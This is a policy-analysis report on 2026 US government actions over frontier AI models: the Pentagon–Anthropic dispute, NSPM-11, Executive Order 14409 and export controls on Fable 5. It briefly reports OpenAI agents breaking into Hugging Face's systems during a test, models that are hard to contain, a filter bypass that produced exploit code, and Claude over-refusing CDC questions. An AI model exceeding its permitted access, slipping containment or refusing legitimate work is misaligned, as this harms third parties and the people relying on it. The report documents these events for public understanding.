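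### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted tighter restrictions than vetted access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies, reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe for the public. They were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some people wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Under one version of the internal-use proposal, outsiders would get products built with the best model but not the model itself.

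Companies already use some models only internally. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called such exploratory models a standard part of its research.

Using the model only internally would prevent misuse by customers and copying from its outputs, but not theft. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls unreleased models both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious, overlooked vulnerability. Internal use also would not prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct it. The employees largely feared loss of control, since the sources told Mills that the newest models were hard to contain even in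 internal tests.

An incident earlier in 2026 had already shown that a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. In response to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

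Defenders would also lose out if the next model stayed inside Anthropic. Project Glasswing worked because companies could run the model on their private code. Anthropic's staff could still scan open-source projects, but banks and power companies would have to hand over their code or go without the scans. Outsiders would also know less about what the model could do.

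## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the June 2026 memorandum on military AI

While Anthropic was choosing which companies could use Mythos Preview, it was suing a customer, the US Department of War. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on military use of its models, but the department would accept no limits except the law. They disagree about whether a supplier can still restrict a model after a government has bought it.

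### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, including many facts that neither side disputes. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, killing without a human decision).

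Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see the department's questions, alter the model or switch it off. It would learn of a breach only if somebody reported one.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the strategy memorandum that set up Open Arsenal required a similar clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, writing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He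 also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

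Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws.

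Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, had questioned one use of Claude and had become hostile in the press. He later explained the complaint about approving operations by describing a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. The complaint about questioning a use of Claude concerned an Anthropic executive's remark to another supplier, and Amodei had since told the department that the company did not object to that use.

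The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws Hegseth had used go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during an armed conflict. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

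Lin found that the department had largely abandoned its original reason. Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model already in use, so the government instead argued that the company might hide harmful behaviour in a future version. But the department tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left distrust of the company as its only remaining reason. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids.

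Other official conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how the government could use Mythos.

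The majority in Washington read the same events differently. In an opinion quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The department gave it a contract anyway, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The department acted only when the talks failed, so Katsas concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

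The timing cannot settle this question, because Amodei's refusal and his public criticism came in the same statement, on 26 February. Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the term, and he did not ask the company to stop talking, which supports Katsas's view. Michael's memo supports Lin's view, because it lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the things that turned a business dispute into a security threat. Both motives were probably present. The ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic looks most like punishment, because the department could have just stopped buying from Anthropic if it only disliked the terms.

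The judges also interpreted different wording. The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had in mind deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She argued that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk just for being willing to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but its account of this danger closely follows the dissent.

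On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would agree to. For now, the department may keep Claude out of purchases covered by the 2018 law. The Washington ruling does not by itself undo Lin's decision, which concerns the other law and the wider bans.

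### Elected officials and unwilling suppliers

The government's case begins with accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also have to plan around their equipment. If a forbidden use became urgent during an attack, an exception that required a phone call to the company could come too late.

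A second argument is that if tests cannot reveal everything a model might do, the buyer must rely partly on the seller's good faith. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The need for trust is a real difficulty, but it applies to every supplier of such models, including those that accept the department's terms.

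Anthropic argues that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. An error that might only waste an analyst's afternoon when a chatbot makes it could kill the wrong people in an autonomous weapon. A supplier has good reason to refuse to sell a product for a use it believes the product is unfit for, and so far nobody has shown that Claude is fit for use in autonomous weapons.

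The argument from fitness applies better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance. Anthropic's own reasoning implies that a more reliable model would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons. But a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier, and Anthropic's main complaint there is that the law is out of date. That is a political judgement, which elected officials have a stronger claim to make. But it also concerns how far those officials may watch the people who elect them, so leaving it to the executive branch alone is unwise.

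In peacetime, with several suppliers, both principles can hold, because the company can decline and the government can buy elsewhere. Lin's ruling allows for this by leaving the department free to choose another vendor. The principles conflict when the government depends on one supplier, as the six-month transition suggests it did. The sensible remedy is to have more suppliers and to agree on the terms before the model goes into use. Labelling an American company a saboteur does more harm, because it gives other firms a reason to avoid defence work or keep quiet about their products' faults. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's request for a rehearing argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

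### What the memorandum orders

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were still before the courts, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but several clauses deal with the problems the dispute raised.

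| Section | What it orders | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay" | None |
| 2(c) | Ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or secretly change a system in use | None |
| 3(a) | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, then review it every year | 3 September 2026 |
| 3(b) | End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | None |
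| 3(d) | Issue a classified annex on sensitive national security issues | 3 September 2026 |
| 4(a) | Change purchasing rules so that agencies quickly get leading models from several vendors | 3 October 2026 |

The stated aim of Section 4(a) is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. An ordinary customer can use a new model on the day of its release, while staff on classified networks have to wait for contracts and security tests. The Pentagon had already begun to widen its choice. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

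The department told Lin's court that a supplier might hide harmful behaviour in a new version of its model. Testing is the main defence against that, but staff who must adopt each new model without delay have less time to test it. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and sets a deadline of 3 October for agencies to submit standard methods, but it does not explain whether they should delay adoption or shorten the test when a test takes months.

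Section 2(c) most directly addresses the fear of a supplier's veto. Much of it was already true of Claude, since Anthropic could not access a model on the department's computers. The clause matters more for systems that run on a company's own servers, where the company can cut off a customer in seconds.

The clause is less clear about refusals. Refusals that come from training are in the model's weights, so they remain when a government copies the model to a closed network. If a model refuses to help with a certain weapon, an agency could argue that the company has kept the ability to "prevent use of" the system. The company could reply that the agency knew about the refusals when it accepted the model. The published text does not resolve this, so the answer will probably depend on the contracts.

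Section 3(b) enforces the policy by requiring agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with it. A single refusal would not obviously meet that description, but a company that asks for the same limit in every negotiation might. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year where they need the supplier for national security, and must report each one to two of the president's assistants. The government can therefore keep using a model whose maker it has officially rejected, as some agencies did with Mythos.

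The classified annex limits what outsiders can learn. It could contain rules on weapons design, exceptions to the public text or just a list of sensitive projects. In the public text, the White House promises that agencies will respect civil liberties and that commanders will answer for how they use AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the civil liberties promise as lip service. That may be too harsh, but readers can't check without seeing the annex.

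### Assured use

These clauses are meant to give the military assured use, meaning confidence that a model will be available and will do what its users ask, whatever its maker thinks of the task. The military does not object to civilians using the same model.

A government can therefore have assured use of a model without exclusive access to it, and vice versa. With a firm contract and its own copy of the weights, the Pentagon could count on using a model even if anyone else could rent it. A government could also be the only customer for a secret model and still depend on the company's engineers to keep it running. The memorandum does not tell companies to withhold models from the public or ask them to provide models before release. Executive Order 14409 covers pre-release access.

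Other parts of the memorandum do reflect a desire to exclude rivals. It promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, and section 4(c) directs agencies to help willing companies protect their models from theft and distillation. These protections against copying would make sense even if the Pentagon had no dispute with any supplier. The clauses against a supplier's veto address a separate problem, which would exist even if the United States had no technological lead to protect.

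The Pentagon's assured use of a model should, on its own, worry other states less than being excluded from that model, because a rival that can rent it too loses nothing when the Pentagon's contract becomes firmer. The rival may worry more about what the contract no longer forbids, since an opponent whose weapons can kill without a human decision might act faster in a crisis. The language of permanent advantage is also unlikely to reassure it.

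### Company limits on weapons design

The two limits in the dispute concerned how the military used Claude, and neither, by its own terms, would have stopped someone from using the model to design or improve a missile or a nuclear warhead. The dispute still disrupted work at the nuclear laboratories. In March NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and it sent the company stop-work orders. The flight test of Aires Tide still went ahead in May because that project used a model from OpenAI.

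The dispute shows why one supplier's refusal is a weak check on a state. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If each of eight suppliers independently had a 90% chance of refusing a weapons project, the chance that all eight would refuse would be 0.9^8, or about 43%, leaving the government a 57% chance of finding at least one willing supplier. Real suppliers also see what happens to each other, and the treatment of Anthropic gives the rest a reason to agree.

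The government could do without a willing supplier. Section 2(b) of the White House memorandum allows agencies to build their own models or adapt open-source ones, whose refusals they could remove.

Refusals that a company builds into its service do have some effect. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which inconvenienced people doing legitimate work. The refusals lasted only until the agency complained and Anthropic worked with it to get round the problem. A weapons laboratory would presumably get the same help, as the specially configured guardrails on its OpenAI model suggest.

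A company's limits on how its AI is used can still slow a government down and force it to explain itself. The public learned a good deal about the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" because Anthropic refused it and then sued, which brought Michael's memo and the private emails into court. There would be no such record if a company signed quietly. Making this information public may be the most useful thing a supplier's refusal can do, but it depends on a company being willing to risk billions of dollars in revenue, as Anthropic told the court it did.

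When a company no longer sets its own limits, the law is supposed to limit how its AI is used. "All lawful uses" still excludes chemical and biological weapons, which the United States has banned by treaty and statute, but it allows new nuclear warheads, cyber weapons and most autonomous weapons. The main rules on military use of autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, warns that the update ordered in June could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

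The remaining checks are mostly within the executive branch. Commanders answer to the officials who want faster adoption, and the appeals court in Washington has said that it owes the department "more deference" on national security. Congress could write limits on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance into law, which would answer Thayer's objection that no company should set them. The limits would bind every supplier and every later administration until Congress changed them. Foreign governments could also read them, but can only guess what a classified annex contains.

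## Government first access and the cut-off of foreign users, June to October 2026

Three days before he signed the memorandum on military AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to show the government their strongest models before anyone else gets them. The order describes this as voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both off for all its customers. By the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI were working out with the government who could use their newest models.

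### How the order works

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials build a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

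The 30 days come before the partners get access, although press reports often describe them as coming before the public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold, so the order would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at designing missiles or pathogens but ordinary at attacking computers.

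Under Section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, that draft was also voluntary, but it gave the government 90 days and lacked the clause about licences. The administration may have given up little by including the clause, since another Just Security article argues that a president could not lawfully create such a licence without a statute.

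The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that early review may reveal sooner how a model could be abused. It also notes that a major developer could decline to take part, officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The government would also create another target for foreign spies by collecting sensitive details about unreleased models.

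### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. The two use the same underlying model with different filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using either one, wherever they were. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, the Miami Herald reports.

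Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A measure aimed at foreigners therefore also cut off every American customer, including companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

The letter did not describe the danger, but Anthropic learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

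That is a company's account of its own product, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. But if the account is right, Chinese models could already supply everything the ban kept from China. According to a person close to Anthropic quoted by the Miami Herald, the government had also tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved filters and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

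### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the department inform a company that it needs a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security reports that Commerce has often sent these notices, known as "is informed" letters, about semiconductor exports to China.

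Both powers apply to exports. American law already treats some transfers inside the country as exports. For example, a firm that gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California may have "exported" it to the engineer's home country. The directive extended this idea to anyone who asks a model a question and reads the answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat access to the model as an export. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department also concluded that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the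 department does not have it yet.

The government's strongest argument is that access could eventually transfer the technology through distillation, in which a new model is trained on an existing model's outputs. The Harvard essay replies that the rules do not treat giving someone a compiled program as a release, even though an engineer can work back from it to the source code. Distillation seems a stronger case for restricting access than compiled programs do, because companies now routinely use it to catch up. But the same reasoning would apply to every model on sale, not just the two at issue.

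The rule about military intelligence also fits a worldwide ban poorly, because it covers only certain users in certain countries. The directive applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for the legal and factual basis in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told the committee that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may answer the question for the department's power to send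 such letters, but it doesn't clearly do so for its power to identify emerging technologies under the 2018 law.

### Access returns in stages

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The version with fewer filters came back first, while the version built for general use stayed unavailable. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who had the model and did not trust the filters to prevent misuse by unvetted users.

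Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In a post quoted by GovConWire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the government's testers, and supply computing power for the tests. Some of this continued existing work, but the promises also gave the government much of what it had asked companies to volunteer in the order.

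OpenAI accepted similar but milder limits. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

### Who chooses the users

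On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House would decide which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner, through a new programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied the report, saying decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

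The June order set up Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for software flaws, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order gives it no role in choosing users. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* quotes an announcement that also concerns scanning and repair. If CNBC's sources were right, the programme had grown beyond its published purpose within days of its launch. The official's denial is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic in June. However, any government control over the choice of users does not seem to have stayed very tight, because by October Anthropic was taking applications from security professionals on any paid plan.

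The framework meant to settle these matters was ready by the order's August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Officials showed it to selected companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even those companies are essentially relying on memory.

The known details come from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several agencies share the review. During the 30 days, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

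In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework touches on a gap in many earlier proposals, which did not cover a company's internal use of unreleased models. The word may instead mean only government employees, whose access the order also wanted to restrict. Either way, officials asked for models as close to release as possible, so a company could use an early version internally for months before anyone from the government saw it.

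Open-weight models are exempt, but *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering an extension to such models. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued in September to obtain the text, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

### A licence in all but name?

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, one that works like a licence without being called one. Conner makes the argument at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government now sets the standard, sees the model early, influences who gets it next and has shown that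 it can take a product off the market. According to Nolan, Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank that opposes heavy regulation, uses the same phrase.

Under a licensing system, a firm needs permission to sell and faces a penalty for selling without it. Anthropic was in that position for 18 days in June. OpenAI received only a request, but it came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Kessler removed some of the ambiguity in July, when he warned that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer did not take the order's path, so a company would be unwise to treat that path as optional.

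Still, both interventions came before the framework existed, and a finished procedure might make such improvised orders less likely. Conner also accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president acting alone and in secret, without a court or Congress able to check the reasons.

### Five reasons for going first

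Officials and documents give several reasons for seeing a model first or keeping it from others. They require very different degrees of exclusion.

| Reason | Where it appears | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repair systems before attackers have a similar model | Order 14409, which offers partners early access to protect critical infrastructure | Early access for many defenders |
| Avoid surprise | Congressional Research Service, on finding ways to abuse a model sooner | Early notice to testers |
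| Deny rivals the model | The 12 June letter, which cites foreign military intelligence | Exclusion of rivals, but not of allies |
| Keep sources and methods secret | The order's classified benchmark | A secret test, but not a secret model |
| Gain a military lead | The June memorandum, which promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" | Exclusive use for as long as the lead should last |

Repairing software flaws goes better when more people can help. Browsers and operating systems run in every country, and the maintainer of a crucial piece of open-source software may live in any of them. The government needs early notice to protect its own systems, but by shutting out foreign defenders in June, it slowed the repairs that the order was meant to speed up.

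Avoiding surprise also requires only advance notice, but a month before release may not be enough. Anthropic, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's filters before the launch, yet the report from Amazon reached the government within three days of the launch. Testers need continued access after release, when many more people are trying to break the filters.

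Denying a model to rivals requires excluding some users, but a list of countries and organisations can be enough. A ban on all foreigners has the advantage of also blocking a foreign intelligence service that hides behind an account in a friendly country, but strong identity checks deal with this with less harm. Any denial is also temporary. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months, as Epoch AI estimated for cyber ability in October, a rival shut out in June could download something similar by the new year.

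The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified. An obvious reason is that a published test would show which attacks worry the NSA and perhaps how the agency carries out its own. Developers could also train their models to score just below the threshold. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they do not explain why the White House also withholds the length of the review, the reviewers' duties and the rules for choosing partners.

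Only the search for a military lead requires exclusive access, and the order provides very little of it. The preview lasts at most 30 days, followed by whatever time the partners have, and then a rival can try to rent the model like anyone else. A month of private use could matter in cyber operations, where a flaw is valuable until someone fixes it. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries. A month would do almost nothing for missile or warhead development, where the weapons laboratories' isolated computers and secret outputs matter far more than early access to a commercial model.

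### Objections to the arrangement

The most common complaint is that the criteria are secret. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official replies that a document need not be broadcast to everyone just because it is unclassified. That is legally true, but a developer who hasn't seen the criteria can't tell whether its next model will qualify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise in which the government keeps the tests classified but publishes a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

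Another objection is that the NSA judges models against a threshold its own director chooses, and also has operational uses for those models. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep a strong model, or the flaws it has found, from others a little longer. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

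The government can argue that few civilian offices understand offensive cyber operations as well as the NSA does. The director must consult other officials, and the August framework reportedly divides the review among several agencies. These measures add expertise but only some independence, because no outsider can examine the threshold and the order provides no appeal. The NSA could write the test and let a civilian body apply it.

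Critics also fear that companies and government will gain too much influence over each other. RUSI, a British defence research institute, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that without a shared standard, developers have to negotiate individually and are easier to pressure. A company that gives the government early access can also gain contracts and an advantage over competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while smaller developers had to guess at its contents. Some smaller developers that publish open-weight models worry that customers will prefer closed products that appear to have government approval.

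The White House says it is talking to "many more" companies than those three. Weaker developers may gain from being left out, since they have no review to wait for. But neither point answers Conner's objection that outsiders could not see if a president rewarded friends. One example in the essay is a White House that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. A published list of partners would make such favoritism much harder.

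Some of the president's allies dislike the restrictions for a different reason. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in June that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 17 July, with results close to those of Fable and GPT-5.6, Sacks wrote: "This is how you lose the AI race." The timing does not support this very well, because Kimi K3 appeared five weeks after the directive and Moonshot must have begun work on it before then. An 18-day interruption cannot explain how a rival caught up, though repeated delays could drive customers away from American companies.

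### How allies responded

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the cut-off ended that access within days. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the episode "another wake-up call" for Europe. Allies have some reason to fear such reversals. In 1946, Congress ended Britain's wartime share in American atomic research.

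European officials nevertheless kept asking for the American model. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July a Commission spokesman looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic and said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, the week before. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help to set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

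Most national AI projects are older than the directive, so they are not consequences of it. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February 2026. Singapore was already building its national programme on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries, and traces much of the distrust behind them to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

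Two larger plans appeared around the time of the cut-off. The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes a proposed law to expand computing infrastructure and a strategy for European open-source tools. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI mentions both as part of a push that American restrictions may strengthen. A draft law and an industrial consortium take months to prepare, so work on both plans must predate the letter, which was sent only days or weeks before they were announced, though the cut-off may make them easier to fund.

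Chinese open-weight models give other governments a cheaper way to protect themselves against a cut-off. Nobody in Washington can switch off a model that a ministry has copied to its own computers. RUSI reports that Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and that Huawei markets models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. These sales and downloads began long before June, so they are evidence that an alternative exists but not that the directive drove people to it. A shift to Chinese models would show up in new contracts or cancelled American ones, but so far the reaction has been mostly statements.

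A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would likely work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere has models to sell to such governments, but the remark fits what the Europeans did in June and July.

### China and the exemption for open models

China's visible response has come from its companies. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's newer Qwen models compete directly with the American products, and the August framework does not restrict them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework depends on developers' cooperation and was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models.

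The administration has considered other tools, including the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American suppliers that lack a licence, and restrictions on American firms that host Chinese models. These could reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States, but they would not stop weapons designers in China from using them.

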